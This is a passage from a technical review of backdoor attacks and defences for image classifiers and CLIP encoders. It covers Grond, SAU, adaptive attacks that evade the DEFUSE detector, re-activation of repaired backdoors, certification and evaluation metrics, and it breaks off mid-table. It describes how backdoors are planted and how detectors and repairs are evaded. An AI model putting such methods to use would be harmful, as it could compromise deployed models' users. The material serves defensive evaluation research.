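In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe an attack called Grond, whose trigger is a universal adversarial perturbation. The attacker trains a separate network on clean data and uses PGD to find one perturbation that pushes all images towards the target class. On CIFAR-10, the perturbation changes no pixel value by more than 8/255. The attacker then adds it to correctly labelled images of the target class.

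The attacker also controls the training. After each epoch, they look for units that are unusually sensitive to changes in their input and replace those units' weights with the layer's average. This spreads the backdoor over many units, so defences that look for a few suspicious ones find little.

The table shows Grond before and after adversarial training on CIFAR-10, for three network designs:

| Network | ASR before | ASR after | Clean accuracy after | Accuracy under PGD after |
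|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 98.04% | 89.69% | 88.56% | 62.24% |
| VGG16 | 90.10% | 85.78% | 85.64% | 59.75% |
| DenseNet-121 | 81.07% | 64.30% | 86.67% | 58.66% |

The backdoor clearly survives adversarial training in all three networks. The training does lower the attack success rate by almost 17 points for DenseNet-121, although Xu and colleagues state that it causes no decrease.

The last column is hard to reconcile with the second. For ResNet-18, an ASR of 89.69% on the nine other classes means that the trigger alone causes errors on about 81% of all test images. If the PGD test had searched a ball containing the trigger and found the worst perturbation, accuracy would have been at most about 19%, but it was 62.24%. Either the test used a smaller budget than the trigger's 8/255, or PGD missed a perturbation that causes errors on most images. The second possibility would be an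 example of the isolated peak that Mądry and colleagues could not rule out.

Xu and colleagues report neither the budget of the adversarial training nor whether they trained a new network from scratch. If the budget was well below 8/255, the trigger would lie outside the L-infinity ball used in training. If they continued training the attacker's finished network, the experiment tests whether adversarial training removes a backdoor, not whether it stops a model from learning one.

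### What accounts for the different results

The experiments differ in more than the trigger:

| Test | Largest change to a pixel value | Labels of poisoned images | Poisoned share | Training budget | ASR after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manoj and Blum, "X" on MNIST | 0.3 | False | 5–30% | 0.3 | 0–6% |
| Gao and colleagues, patch | Up to 1 | Correct | 0.5% | 12/255 | 100% |
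| Zhao and Wressnegger, patch | Up to 1 | False | 10% | 8/255 | 100% |
| Zhao and Wressnegger, blended | Up to 0.1 | False | 10% | 8/255 | 3.37% |
| Grond, ResNet-18 | 0.03 | Correct | 5% | Not reported | 89.69% |

Whether a trigger fits inside the L-infinity ball doesn't reliably predict whether adversarial training will suppress it. Adversarial training suppressed the blended trigger, which could change a value by about three times the budget, but not Grond's trigger, which is the smallest in the table. Zhao and Wressnegger's test predicts their own results better. It trains an ordinary network on the data and checks whether a small perturbation changes the network's prediction on triggered images. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can still apply the test to every image, as Zhao and Wressnegger's filter does.

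False labels help the defender because they create the contradiction that Manoj and Blum's argument depends on. An attacker who uses correct labels avoids it. Grond uses correct labels, and its trigger also contains features that networks already associate with the target class, so the poisoned images and their labels agree with the clean data. Correct labels alone don't explain why Grond survives, because Gao and colleagues' composite training reduced the ASR of the label-consistent attack, which also leaves labels correct, to 0.18% on CIFAR-10.

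The share of poisoned data also matters. Zhao and Wressnegger found that adversarial training alone can suppress even patches when that share is low enough. No single level is always safe, since Gao and colleagues' patch survived L-infinity training with only 0.5% of the data poisoned. So little poison may have been enough because their patch was on correctly labelled images, where suppressing natural features helps the attacker.

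## How is robustness to a worst-case trigger measured?

The two Grond figures that were hard to reconcile came from different tests: one applied the known trigger, and the other searched for a new perturbation. Neither is a proof. A full evaluation covers three questions:

| Question | Usual measure | What a good result establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the planted trigger still work? | Attack success rate (ASR) | The model resists that trigger at that strength | Whether another trigger works |
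| Can a new search of the ball find a perturbation that works? | Accuracy under attack | This search failed | Whether a better search would succeed |
| Can anyone prove that no such perturbation exists? | Certified accuracy | Nothing in the ball can push accuracy below the certified level | Triggers outside the ball |

Most of the literature concentrates on the planted trigger. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences, nearly all from leading AI and security conferences. About 65% of the AI papers and 80% of the security papers reported attack success rate (ASR), the most common measure. Only about 48% of the AI papers and 39% of the security papers reported clean accuracy.

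### Recovery accuracy

The SAU results already included *recovery accuracy*, the share of triggered images from outside the target class that the model assigns to their true class:

$$\text{RA} = \frac{\#\{x : y\neq t,\ f(g(x)) = y\}}{\#\{x : y\neq t\}} .$$

Attack success rate (ASR) and recovery accuracy add up to at most 100%, and the remainder is the share of triggered images classified as neither the attacker's target class nor their true class. Wei and colleagues call recovery accuracy "robust accuracy", which elsewhere usually means accuracy under an adversarial attack.

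Their results for the Input-Aware attack on CIFAR-10 show why it matters.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | ASR | Recovery accuracy | DER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning | 91.74% | 0.04% | 44.54% | 99.11% |
| Neural Cleanse | 92.61% | 0.76% | 90.87% | 98.75% |
| SAU | 91.59% | 1.27% | 88.54% | 98.49% |

Fine-pruning has the lowest ASR, but the trigger still makes the model misclassify more than half of the images. That would be enough for an attacker who only wants a stop sign to go unrecognised.

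### The defence effectiveness rating

The last column is the *defence effectiveness rating* (DER), which combines the fall in ASR with the fall in clean accuracy:

$$\text{DER} = \frac{\max(0,\Delta\text{ASR})-\max(0,\Delta\text{ACC})+1}{2},$$

where each $\Delta$ is the value before the defence minus the value after it. For SAU against the BadNets patch on CIFAR-10, ASR falls from 95.03% to 1.53%, a drop of 0.9350, and clean accuracy falls from 91.32% to 89.31%, a drop of 0.0201. The rating is

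$$\frac{0.9350-0.0201+1}{2}\approx 0.957,$$

or about 95.7%.

A defence that changes nothing has a DER of 50%, and so does one that raises the ASR, because the formula ignores increases. If the defender replaced the BadNets model with one that always answers "cat" (and "cat" is not the target), the ASR would be zero, clean accuracy would be 10%, and the DER would be about 57%. The DER also gives a point of accuracy the same weight as a point of ASR, which few users of a traffic-sign classifier would accept. Fine-pruning ranks first in the table above because the formula leaves out recovery accuracy.

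### What an average can hide

Papers often summarise a defence by its mean ASR over several attacks. The table below comes from *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which compares defences against nine ordinary backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10. Each defender had a small set of clean images. RNP and MNP prune suspicious neurons. LMR, the paper's own method, estimates the target class and trains the model to keep clean images from other classes well away from that class.

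| Defence | Mean ASR | Highest ASR | Mean clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-BAU | 15.94% | 38.66% | 90.16% |
| RNP | 13.56% | 99.86% | 93.00% |
| MNP | 3.42% | 20.24% | 93.21% |
| LMR | 0.53% | 1.12% | 95.03% |

An attacker can choose the attack, so the highest ASR is more useful for security than the mean. RNP has a slightly lower mean ASR than I-BAU, but it did nothing to stop DFST, an attack that works on the network's internal features. RNP's mean over the other eight attacks is 2.8%, and DFST alone accounts for more than four fifths of its mean over all nine.

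A mean over attacks also does not measure how much results vary between runs of the same attack. Abad and colleagues ran each of their defences ten times against one BadNets set-up on CIFAR-100. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but the ASR varied widely for more than half of them.

The evaluator also has to test the version of the model that people will use. Some backdoors stay dormant until somebody compresses the network, so testing only the original would miss them. In one attack that Yang and colleagues tested, the trigger worked on 0.40% of images in the original network and on 99.99% after routine pruning removed half of the network.

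### What makes a search credible

The evaluator attacks the finished model from scratch to test whether a new perturbation can fool it. Reusing the perturbations from training would only test whether the model had learned to resist those. If the search finds a perturbation that fools the model, the failure is real, but if it finds none, a stronger search still might.

The evaluator should add steps to the search until accuracy stops falling, then repeat the search from new random starting points. An image counts as robust only if no run finds a perturbation that fools the model. Suppose each run has a 5% chance of finding the one region that fools the model. Twenty runs find it with probability $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%. If the chance per run is 0.1%, twenty runs find it only 2% of the time. Restarts therefore help with failures that are moderately hard to find, but not much with the isolated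 peak in the loss that a planted trigger might create.

In that case, an evaluator who knows the planted trigger can add it to the list of candidates with little extra computation, provided it fits in the ball. The measured accuracy under attack then can't exceed the accuracy under the planted trigger. This would have exposed the inconsistency in the Grond results.

It helps to run attacks with several different losses, because they fail on different images. If two attacks each fool 30% of the images and have none in common, testing with either one alone gives 70% accuracy, but the true figure is at most 40%. For a backdoor, it makes sense to include a targeted search for every class, since an untargeted search may miss the attacker's target class.

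**Held-out images.** A universal perturbation will look more harmful on the images it was fitted to than it is on others. The evaluator should therefore fit it on one set of images and score it on another. Neither set should include the images the defender used for the repair, since the model has already learned to resist shared perturbations on those.

**Misleading gradients.** A model can defeat PGD without being robust. Take a network and multiply its final scores by 1,000. Its answers stay the same, but its probability for the predicted class gets so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to exactly 1. For a correctly classified image, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is then zero, so PGD never leaves its starting point. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, list warning signs of such problems:

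- A one-step attack does more damage than a many-step one.
- An attack that sees only the model's outputs beats one that uses its gradients.
- Random sampling finds failures where the gradient search finds none.
- Accuracy stays above zero even with an unlimited budget, which should let the attacker replace the whole image.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Evaluators who choose their own step sizes and losses can easily choose badly. *AutoAttack*, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, removes most of those choices by running four attacks with fixed settings:

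1. a version of PGD that raises the cross-entropy loss and shortens its steps when progress stalls;
2. the same search aimed at individual wrong classes, with a different loss;
3. a search for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer;
4. a search that tries random square-shaped changes and uses only the model's outputs.

The loss in the second attack deals with the scaling trick. In its basic form it is

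$$-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_y$ is the model's score for the correct class and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are its highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every score by 1,000 changes the top and the bottom equally and leaves the loss as it was.

Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to more than 50 published models. In all but one case, accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, often by more than ten percentage points. For instance, the network that Zhao and colleagues trained with a weight penalty was less than half as accurate under AutoAttack as under PGD.

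*RobustBench* is a public leaderboard that ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack, with a budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10. In 2024, a leading network from Bartoldson and colleagues reached about 74%, compared with about 94% on clean images. SAU searches a ball more than six times as wide, so a model repaired by SAU is unlikely to resist every perturbation in it. The repaired model's low ASR means only that known triggers no longer work.

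RobustBench can't show how robust a model is to a worst-case backdoor trigger. The models in its standard entries have no planted trigger, and AutoAttack perturbs each image separately, so a poor score doesn't show that any single pattern works on many images. The leaderboard also excludes models that use randomness or run an optimisation for each input, because fixed attacks are a poor test of these defences, which need attacks designed for them.

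### Attacking the complete defence

In an *adaptive attack*, the attacker knows how the whole defence works and optimises against all of it, including any detector, filter or added noise. A backdoor attacker can adapt both when planting the backdoor and when altering the input later.

Chen, Gui and colleagues (2026) tested both in *DEFUSE*. DEFUSE looks for triggered inputs to image encoders such as CLIP. It passes the suspect encoder's vector for an image to an image generator, which draws a picture from it. A trusted encoder then compares this picture with the original. If a trigger has made the suspect encoder represent a dog as a banana, the generator draws a banana, the similarity is low, and DEFUSE flags the image.

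The *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures a detector's performance in a way that doesn't depend on where the defender sets the alarm threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen triggered image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. DEFUSE's AUROC was between 0.902 and 0.997 for three backdoors with no adaptive attack.

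The adaptive attacker adds a perturbation that makes the two pictures look alike to the trusted encoder:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le 16/255}\ \cos\Big(\phi(x+\delta),\ \phi\big(G(f(x+\delta))\big)\Big),$$

where $f$ is the suspect encoder, $G$ the generator and $\phi$ the trusted encoder. The attack used 20 PGD steps of 2/255, with gradients running through the entire chain, and the AUROC fell to 0.78. The defenders then added random noise to the perturbed images, and it rose to 0.90.

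In that test, the attacker computed the perturbations before the noise was added and couldn't revise them afterwards. The 0.90 was therefore measured against an attacker who doesn't know about the noise. An attacker who knew about it could average the gradient over many random draws of the noise and look for a perturbation that still works under most of them. Chen and colleagues conclude that DEFUSE withstands attackers with full knowledge of it, but the noise result doesn't support that.

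The 0.78 may also make the defence look weaker than it is. The attacker's formula rewards only similarity and has no term for keeping the backdoor working. A perturbation could therefore score well by making the encoder encode the image as a dog again, which would evade the detector but defeat the attack. A complete adaptive attack would have to evade the detector and still produce the banana.

In Chen and colleagues' other test, the attacker added up to 30,000 triggered images, about 3.3% of the total, to the generator's training data. This made little difference to detection.

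Some researchers report adaptive attacks that beat their own defences. In *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, Guo, Pintor and colleagues (2025) trained a network on suspect data with the help of ten clean images per class. They kept the attack success rate below 2% against three standard attacks on CIFAR-10. They then designed an attack with full knowledge of the method, and it succeeded. They regard that attacker as unrealistically strong and outside the scope of the defence.

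They also attribute the success to the trigger transferring well between networks, which makes it closer to an adversarial example than to a backdoor. This suggests a useful control for any test of a planted trigger, which is to try the trigger on a network trained on clean data. If the trigger works there too, the poisoned data can't be the whole reason for a high ASR, and removing the backdoor won't stop the attack.

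Abad and colleagues count adaptive tests in about 58% of papers, although their introduction says researchers "almost never" test defences against adaptive attackers. The count is the better evidence, but it doesn't measure the quality of the tests and would presumably include one like the test with DEFUSE's noise. All 12 attacks in LMR's main comparison predate the defence. An attacker who knew that LMR begins by guessing a single target class might plant several triggers with different targets.

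### Proving that no perturbation works

Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on the true worst-case accuracy, and certified accuracy is a lower bound. *Interval bound propagation* is one simple way to obtain a certificate. The evaluator starts with the range each pixel can take, such as 0.47 to 0.53, and calculates the range of every value in the first layer, then the second, and so on to the final scores. If the lowest possible score for the correct class is above the highest possible score for every other class, no perturbation in the ball can change the answer.

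The ranges grow too wide because the calculation treats values as independent even when they are related. If $x$ lies between −0.1 and 0.1, then $x-x$ is always 0, but subtracting the two ranges gives −0.2 to 0.2. Over many layers, such errors can make a robust network impossible to certify. Certified training adjusts the network to keep the ranges narrow, which usually lowers clean accuracy.

Xu and Singh compared CITRUS, their training method for universal perturbations, with three methods that train for per-input certificates. The table sets CITRUS against whichever of the three had the highest certified accuracy. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then certified accuracy against universal perturbations:

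| Dataset and budget | CITRUS | Best per-input method |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.27%, 98.41% | 99.19%, 98.65% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.04%, 95.61% | 98.75%, 95.37% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.45%, 66.98% | 79.76%, 66.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 63.12%, 39.88% | 52.38%, 41.57% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 35.62%, 26.27% | 28.98%, 24.71% |

CITRUS mainly improves clean accuracy. Its certificates are about as strong as before and give only weak protection against a backdoor. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a universal perturbation could cause errors on up to 60.12% of images, so by the earlier bound $A\le\rho_{\text{uni}}/(1-\pi)$, the certificate rules out only an ASR above 67%. That is still better than the near-zero certificates for adversarially trained networks, which don't rule out any ASR.

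### Guarantees that cover the training data

A certificate for a finished network takes the network's weights as fixed, so it does not account for changes to the training data. In *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*, Saxena, Schuchardt and colleagues (2026) prove that a prediction would stay the same even if a backdoor attacker added or removed up to $k$ training examples and also changed the test image by a limited L2 distance.

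The method makes both training and prediction partly random, so no single change can affect the outcome much. In one version, the defender splits the training data into $N$ parts, trains a network on each, and adds random noise to the test image. Let $p_1$ be the probability that a randomly chosen network gives the most likely answer for the noisy image, and $p_2$ the probability that it gives the second most likely answer.

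The proof borrows from *differential privacy*, a theory of how much one person's data can affect a published result. For each number $\tau$, one calculates a $\beta(\tau)$ such that every possible event satisfies

$$\Pr[\text{event, untampered}]\ \le\ e^{\tau}\,\Pr[\text{event, tampered}]+\beta(\tau).$$

Rearranging this gives a minimum probability after tampering. Applied to the events "the answer is the leading class" and "the answer is not the runner-up", it shows that the prediction can't change if

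$$\max_{\tau}\,e^{-\tau}\big(p_1-\beta(\tau)\big)+\max_{\tau}\,e^{-\tau}\big(1-p_2-\beta(\tau)\big)>1 ,$$

because the leading class must then stay more probable than the runner-up. For the split-data version, Saxena and colleagues show that

$$\beta(\tau)=\frac kN+\Big(1-\frac kN\Big)\beta_{\text{noise}}(\tau),$$

where $\beta_{\text{noise}}$ covers the change to the test image alone.

With 100 parts and an attacker who changes ten training examples but leaves the test image alone, $\beta(0)$ is 0.1, so the prediction is safe if $p_1-p_2$ is above 0.2. Counting votes gives the same threshold, because ten networks that switch from the leader to the runner-up close a gap of 20 votes. If the attacker can also move the test image by half the noise's standard deviation, $\beta(0)$ rises to about 0.28, and a gap of 0.56 is enough.

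The formula also gives only a small guarantee. With 100 parts, as in the CIFAR-10 experiments, no gap is large enough once the attacker changes 50 examples, so the certificate holds for at most 49 changed images out of 50,000 in the training set, or about 0.1%. Most attacks described so far poison between 0.5% and 10%.

The limit on the test image is also tight. One of the MNIST experiments allows an L2 change of 0.2. For a 28-by-28 image with values from 0 to 1, the largest L-infinity ball that fits inside this limit has a radius of about 0.007, which is less than two brightness levels.

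Saxena and colleagues also certify networks trained with DP-SGD, which limits each example's influence on every weight update and adds noise to the update. Certifying these networks requires training many of them to estimate the probabilities.

### What happens when others repeat the tests

Abad and colleagues found that about 73% of the papers they reviewed test on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and about 20% use the full ImageNet. To see whether results generalise, they ran 15 defences against five attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, using four network designs.

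A single measure can be misleading, as the results for I-BAU show. Its ASR varied less between datasets than that of most other defences, which suggests reliability, but it reduced clean accuracy on ImageNet to nearly zero. On CIFAR-100, it left an average ASR of about 25% and a clean accuracy of about 39%. Clean accuracy was similar, at 39.6%, when the network had no backdoor. Neural attention distillation, which also repairs networks after training, kept 68.3% in that case. Few papers include this control, although a defender who only suspects a backdoor will often be repairing a clean model.

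Abad and colleagues used each defence's default settings and acknowledge that this probably underestimates several of them. That matters for I-BAU, whose earlier results also differed widely between studies. But a real defender can't tune the settings to the ASR, so results with the defaults may be close to what a user would get.

Only about 5% of the papers report how long a defence takes to run. Abad and colleagues' successful runs took more than 170 days of computing time, and several defences failed to finish within ten hours.

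## Where does the protection break down?

These guarantees hold only for triggers inside the chosen L-infinity ball, and attackers need not stay within it. A white patch on a dark image changes pixels by almost their full range, which is more than any workable bound allows. Repairs often remove such triggers anyway, and they sometimes fail for reasons that have little to do with the trigger's size. Even after a repair disables the original trigger, an attacker can often find a small new perturbation that produces the target class. Such perturbations also work on networks that never had a backdoor, which weakens them as evidence that the original backdoor survived.

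### Trigger size and budget

A blended trigger changes each value by at most its blending strength $\alpha$, so its L-infinity size is at most $\alpha$. With $\alpha=0.2$, a pattern value of 0.9 over an image value of 0.1 gives a change of 0.16. Only pure white over pure black, or the reverse, gives the full 0.2.

A white patch replaces the pixels beneath it, so a pixel with a value of 0.05 changes by 0.95. That is about 30 times a budget of 8/255 and nearly five times SAU's budget of 0.2.

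The size of a warp is harder to predict, because it depends on the contrast in the image. Take an edge where the values jump from 0.1 to 0.9. Shifting it by 0.4 of a pixel changes a value there by 0.32, though a person would hardly notice. Wei and colleagues measured WaNet's triggers and found an average size of 0.172 on CIFAR-10 and 0.348 on Tiny ImageNet. The table sets these sizes beside the attack success rate (ASR) that remained after SAU, with its budget of 0.2:

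| Trigger | Dataset | Trigger size | ASR after SAU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blended | CIFAR-10 | At most 0.2 | 6.14% |
| WaNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.172 on average | 1.02% |
| WaNet | Tiny ImageNet | 0.348 on average | 85.75% |
| BadNets patch | CIFAR-10 | Up to 1 | 1.53% |
| BadNets patch | Tiny ImageNet | Up to 1 | 0.53% |

Wei and colleagues attribute the failure on Tiny ImageNet to the size of the warp, and call this an important weakness of defences based on adversarial training. The patch doesn't fit that explanation, because SAU removed it on both datasets even though it can lie much further outside the ball than the warp does.

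This is consistent with the theory. The guarantee doesn't cover triggers outside the ball, but the repair may still work against them. One possible reason is that some perturbations inside the ball affect the network much as the patch does, so training against them also weakens the network's response to the patch.

The patch might also disappear simply because the repair continues training on clean images. This is a real possibility on CIFAR-10, where the neural polarizer's extra layer nearly removed the patch after training on clean images alone. It is less likely on Tiny ImageNet, because fine-pruning also continues training on clean images and left the patch's attack success rate there at 99.99%.

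### Failures that size doesn't explain

Another experiment by Wei and colleagues casts doubt on their explanation for WaNet. When they halved SAU's budget to 0.1 on CIFAR-10, the average WaNet trigger was 1.72 times the budget, close to the 1.74 on Tiny ImageNet. SAU still reduced WaNet's ASR on CIFAR-10 to 3.12%, though clean accuracy was 86.22% instead of 91.26%. The blended attack's ASR was 6.06%, about the same as before, although its trigger was now up to twice the budget.

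The Tiny ImageNet experiment also differs from the CIFAR-10 one in ways that could matter. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes instead of 10, so there are many more wrong answers for the search to find, and Wei and colleagues ran SAU for 20 epochs instead of 100. The backdoor was not especially hard to remove, since Neural Cleanse reduced its attack success rate to 0.23%.

SAU can also fail on a trigger that it removes from another network. With 5% of the CIFAR-10 data poisoned by the sinusoidal attack, SAU left an ASR of 0.97% on a ResNet and 73.47% on VGG19. The trigger and the budget were the same, so the trigger's size can't account for the difference. With 10% of the data poisoned, the ASR on VGG19 was 0.11%. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tell whether SAU has removed it.

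### Why not use a larger budget?

On a pixel scale of 0 to 1, a budget of 0.5 lets the search set every pixel to 0.5, which turns any photograph into the same grey square. The classifier can give that square only one answer, so with ten equally common classes its worst-case error is at least 90%, however long the defender trains. To cover a trigger that places a white patch over black pixels, the defence would need a budget of 1.

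SAU places a weaker requirement on the model than ordinary adversarial training does, but it has a similar limit. At a budget of 1, the ball around a photograph of a cat contains every possible image, including every photograph of a dog. If the poisoned model and the model under repair both classify one of those dog photographs correctly, it counts as a shared adversarial example for the cat, because both models give it the same label and that label isn't "cat". The model under repair could then lower its measured risk by misclassifying dogs.

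Conflicts begin well below these extremes. If two images differ by at most $2\varepsilon$ in every value, the image halfway between them lies in both balls. If their labels differ, no model can give the halfway image both correct labels. At a budget of 0.2, this can happen with images that differ by up to 0.4 in every value, such as two dim photographs of different animals. In practice, clean accuracy falls at much smaller budgets. It was already down to about 70% for Gao and colleagues' networks at a budget of 16/255.

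### Robustness to one kind of change may not carry over

Patches and warps change images differently from L-infinity perturbations, but a defender might hope that training against one kind of change also protects against the others. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) tested this on networks without planted backdoors in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*. They trained each network against one type of perturbation, then attacked it with L-infinity perturbations, L2 perturbations, smooth shifts of pixels, and changes of colour. The last column counts an image only if the network classifies it correctly under all four attacks. ImageNette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

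| Dataset | Trained against | L-infinity | L2 | Pixel shifts | Colour changes | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity | 51.44% | 59.48% | 14.87% | 62.48% | 11.90% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 | 28.41% | 69.70% | 2.08% | 44.94% | 1.24% |
| ImageNette | L-infinity | 56.94% | 78.39% | 61.32% | 71.62% | 50.32% |
| ImageNette | L2 | 7.67% | 83.95% | 10.65% | 49.22% | 3.16% |

An attacker who can choose the type of perturbation cuts the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network trained within the L-infinity bound from 51.44% to 11.90%, mostly by shifting pixels. Dai and colleagues also tried twelve attacks, including simulated snow, on a similar network. Its accuracy averaged 48.66%, but it classified only 1.31% of images correctly under all twelve, because different attacks fool it on different images.

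ImageNette is an exception. There, the robustness gained from L-infinity training carried over well to the other three attacks, while the robustness from L2 training did not. How far robustness carries over therefore depends on the dataset, the network and the strength of each attack, so a defender can't assume that it will carry over in either direction.

These figures show that low risk inside the L-infinity ball gives no guarantee against warps in general, but not that an L-infinity-trained network will learn a warping trigger from poisoned data. Dai and colleagues computed the worst shift for each image, whereas WaNet applies one fixed warp to all of them. In Gao and colleagues' tests, L-infinity training did suppress WaNet.

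Fine-tuning a network on one new type of perturbation at a time can weaken its protection against earlier types. When Dai and colleagues fine-tuned the L-infinity-trained CIFAR-10 network on pixel shifts alone, its accuracy under shifts rose to 55.88%, but its accuracy under L-infinity attack fell to 31.14%. After further fine-tuning on colour changes alone, accuracy under shifts fell back to 12.77%. Results were better when they trained on whichever known attack was worse for each image. When they added pixel shifts this way, accuracy was 44.13% under L-infinity attack, 57.38% under shifts and 41.57% under both. Gao and colleagues' composite training likewise combines the two types from the start.

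Dai and colleagues also derive a bound on the gap between two attacks. Let $r_1(x)$ and $r_2(x)$ be the furthest that each attack can move the model's list of class scores for an image $x$, measured with the L2 norm. With high probability, the difference between the two worst-case losses satisfies

$$\mathcal L_1-\mathcal L_2\ \le\ M\,(\bar r_1+\bar r_2)+D ,$$

where $\bar r_1$ and $\bar r_2$ are the averages of these distances over $n$ images, $M$ limits how fast the loss can change with the scores, and $D$ is a margin that shrinks as $n$ grows. If neither attack can move the scores far, the two losses must be similar.

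This suggests penalising how far a perturbation moves the scores. Dai and colleagues did so for L-infinity perturbations on CIFAR-10. Accuracy under all four attacks rose from 11.90% to 29.87%, though the network had not trained on the other three. Clean accuracy fell from 85.93% to 83.18%.

The bound gives a backdoor defender little assurance. It includes a distance for each attack, which is how far that attack moves the network's scores, and the defender can measure this only for the attack they know about. The distance for an unknown attack can be large even when the known one is small, because a backdoor attacker trains the network so that the trigger moves the scores a long way.

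### Can a modified trigger revive the backdoor?

A low ASR shows that the original trigger no longer works, but the backdoor may still be present. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (Zhu, Liang and Wu, 2024) tests whether a slightly altered trigger can reactivate it. Wu also worked on SAU, so this is partly a test of the group's own defence.

In their design, the attacker keeps the original trigger and adds one universal perturbation that changes no value by more than 0.05. In one setting the attacker knows the repaired network's weights. In another, the attacker can only submit images and see the network's scores. Zhu and colleagues planted seven backdoors in CIFAR-10 networks and repaired each in six ways. Two of the repairs are new here: FT-SAM fine-tunes the network in a way that makes its loss less sensitive to small changes in the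 weights, and FST resets the final layer. The table gives average attack success rates:

| Repair | Original trigger | Modified trigger, weights known | Modified trigger, queries only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 57.18% | 97.62% | 71.64% |
| Neural attention distillation (NAD) | 29.04% | 97.16% | 54.04% |
| I-BAU | 6.80% | 84.77% | 60.29% |
| FT-SAM | 4.35% | 95.97% | 75.10% |
| SAU | 2.09% | 91.48% | 43.23% |
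| FST | 2.40% | 96.49% | 55.27% |

The result for SAU matters most here, because SAU trains against L-infinity perturbations of up to 0.2, four times the size of the attacker's addition. But SAU's ball is centred on the clean image, while the attacker starts from the triggered one. A blended trigger can change a pixel value by up to 0.2, so adding another 0.05 can bring the total change to 0.25, which is outside SAU's ball.

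SAU doesn't guarantee full robustness even inside the L-infinity bound. It trains the model only to avoid the poisoned model's wrong answer. Wei and colleagues report that the ordinary adversarial risk stays high with such a large bound.

Attackers may not need access to the repaired network. Zhu and colleagues repaired their own copies of the poisoned networks with other methods, computed a perturbation on those copies, and tried it on the target. With an L2 limit of 1, this gave average success rates of 80.55% against SAU and 70.33% against FST. The published figures for FT-SAM in this test are unreliable because they are identical to I-BAU's figures from the test with known weights for all seven attacks, which suggests a copying error.

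The defender could add random noise to every image before classifying it, which makes the network's scores less informative to an attacker who relies on queries. But when Zhu and colleagues raised the noise from 0.01 to 0.05 on a network repaired with SAU, accuracy fell from 91.31% to 67.95%, while the attack's success rate fell only from 71.99% to 56.74%.

Modifying the trigger also worked on CLIP. After a repair called CleanCLIP, it raised the average attack success rate (ASR) from 26.84% to 80.46%.

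### Clean networks give way too

These success rates need a comparison with networks that never had a backdoor, because universal perturbations fool those as well. Zhu and colleagues ran that control:

| Network and dataset | Weights known: clean | Weights known: repaired | Queries only: clean | Queries only: repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 85.00% | 93.92% | 56.98% | 59.93% |
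| ResNet, Tiny ImageNet | 39.76% | 71.04% | 14.02% | 40.81% |
| ResNet, GTSRB | 53.33% | 67.14% | 50.87% | 61.81% |
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 68.80% | 85.15% | 43.60% | 51.04% |

The first row shows that the attack already succeeds 85.00% of the time on a clean CIFAR-10 ResNet. SAU's 91.48% is only about six points higher, and I-BAU's 84.77% is slightly lower, so most of the apparent revival on CIFAR-10 is the ordinary vulnerability of an undefended network. But a surviving backdoor can still be hidden in an average. I-BAU's figure combines 21.78% for the Input-Aware attack with an average of 95.27% for the other six.

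The evidence is much stronger on Tiny ImageNet. The attack succeeded almost twice as often on repaired networks as on clean ones when the attacker knew the weights, and almost three times as often when the attacker used queries. The backdoor may have left the repaired networks easier to push into the target class. But fine-tuning on a small dataset could also have made them more fragile, since the clean networks had apparently not gone through a repair.

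Zhu and colleagues tried to measure the remaining backdoor more directly. They picked out the neurons that react most to the trigger in the poisoned network and compared their activity on triggered images across models. If $S_l(\cdot)$ is a model's similarity to the poisoned network at layer $l$, on a scale where identical activity scores 1, their *backdoor existence coefficient* is

$$\frac1N\sum_{l=1}^N\frac{S_l(\text{repaired})-S_l(\text{clean})}{1-S_l(\text{clean})} .$$

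The coefficient is 1 for the poisoned network and 0 for the clean one. It stayed well above zero after the repairs, although it was lower for SAU, FT-SAM and I-BAU than for FST. For most attacks, it also correlated strongly with the success of the modified trigger.

A high coefficient doesn't necessarily mean that the backdoor survived. Each repaired network starts from the poisoned network's weights, so its neurons will tend to behave like the poisoned network's for many reasons. If the clean network started from different random weights, its neurons may have completely different functions from those in the same positions in the poisoned network. The coefficient would then partly measure shared starting weights. Its correlation with attack success is better evidence, since every repaired network starts from the same weights.

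### New perturbations after BAN and NAD

In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) did not use the original trigger during the attack. For each clean image, they searched for a small L-infinity perturbation that produces the target class and shifts the network's internal features in the same direction as the original trigger did. They call these perturbations *alternative triggers*, though each one is made for a single image and is not a reusable pattern.

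They tested two repairs on CIFAR-10. BAN fine-tunes the network while adversarial noise disturbs its neurons. NAD trains the network to match the internal attention maps of a clean "teacher" network. The table gives success rates after each repair:

| Planted backdoor | BAN: original trigger | BAN: new perturbations | NAD: original trigger | NAD: new perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
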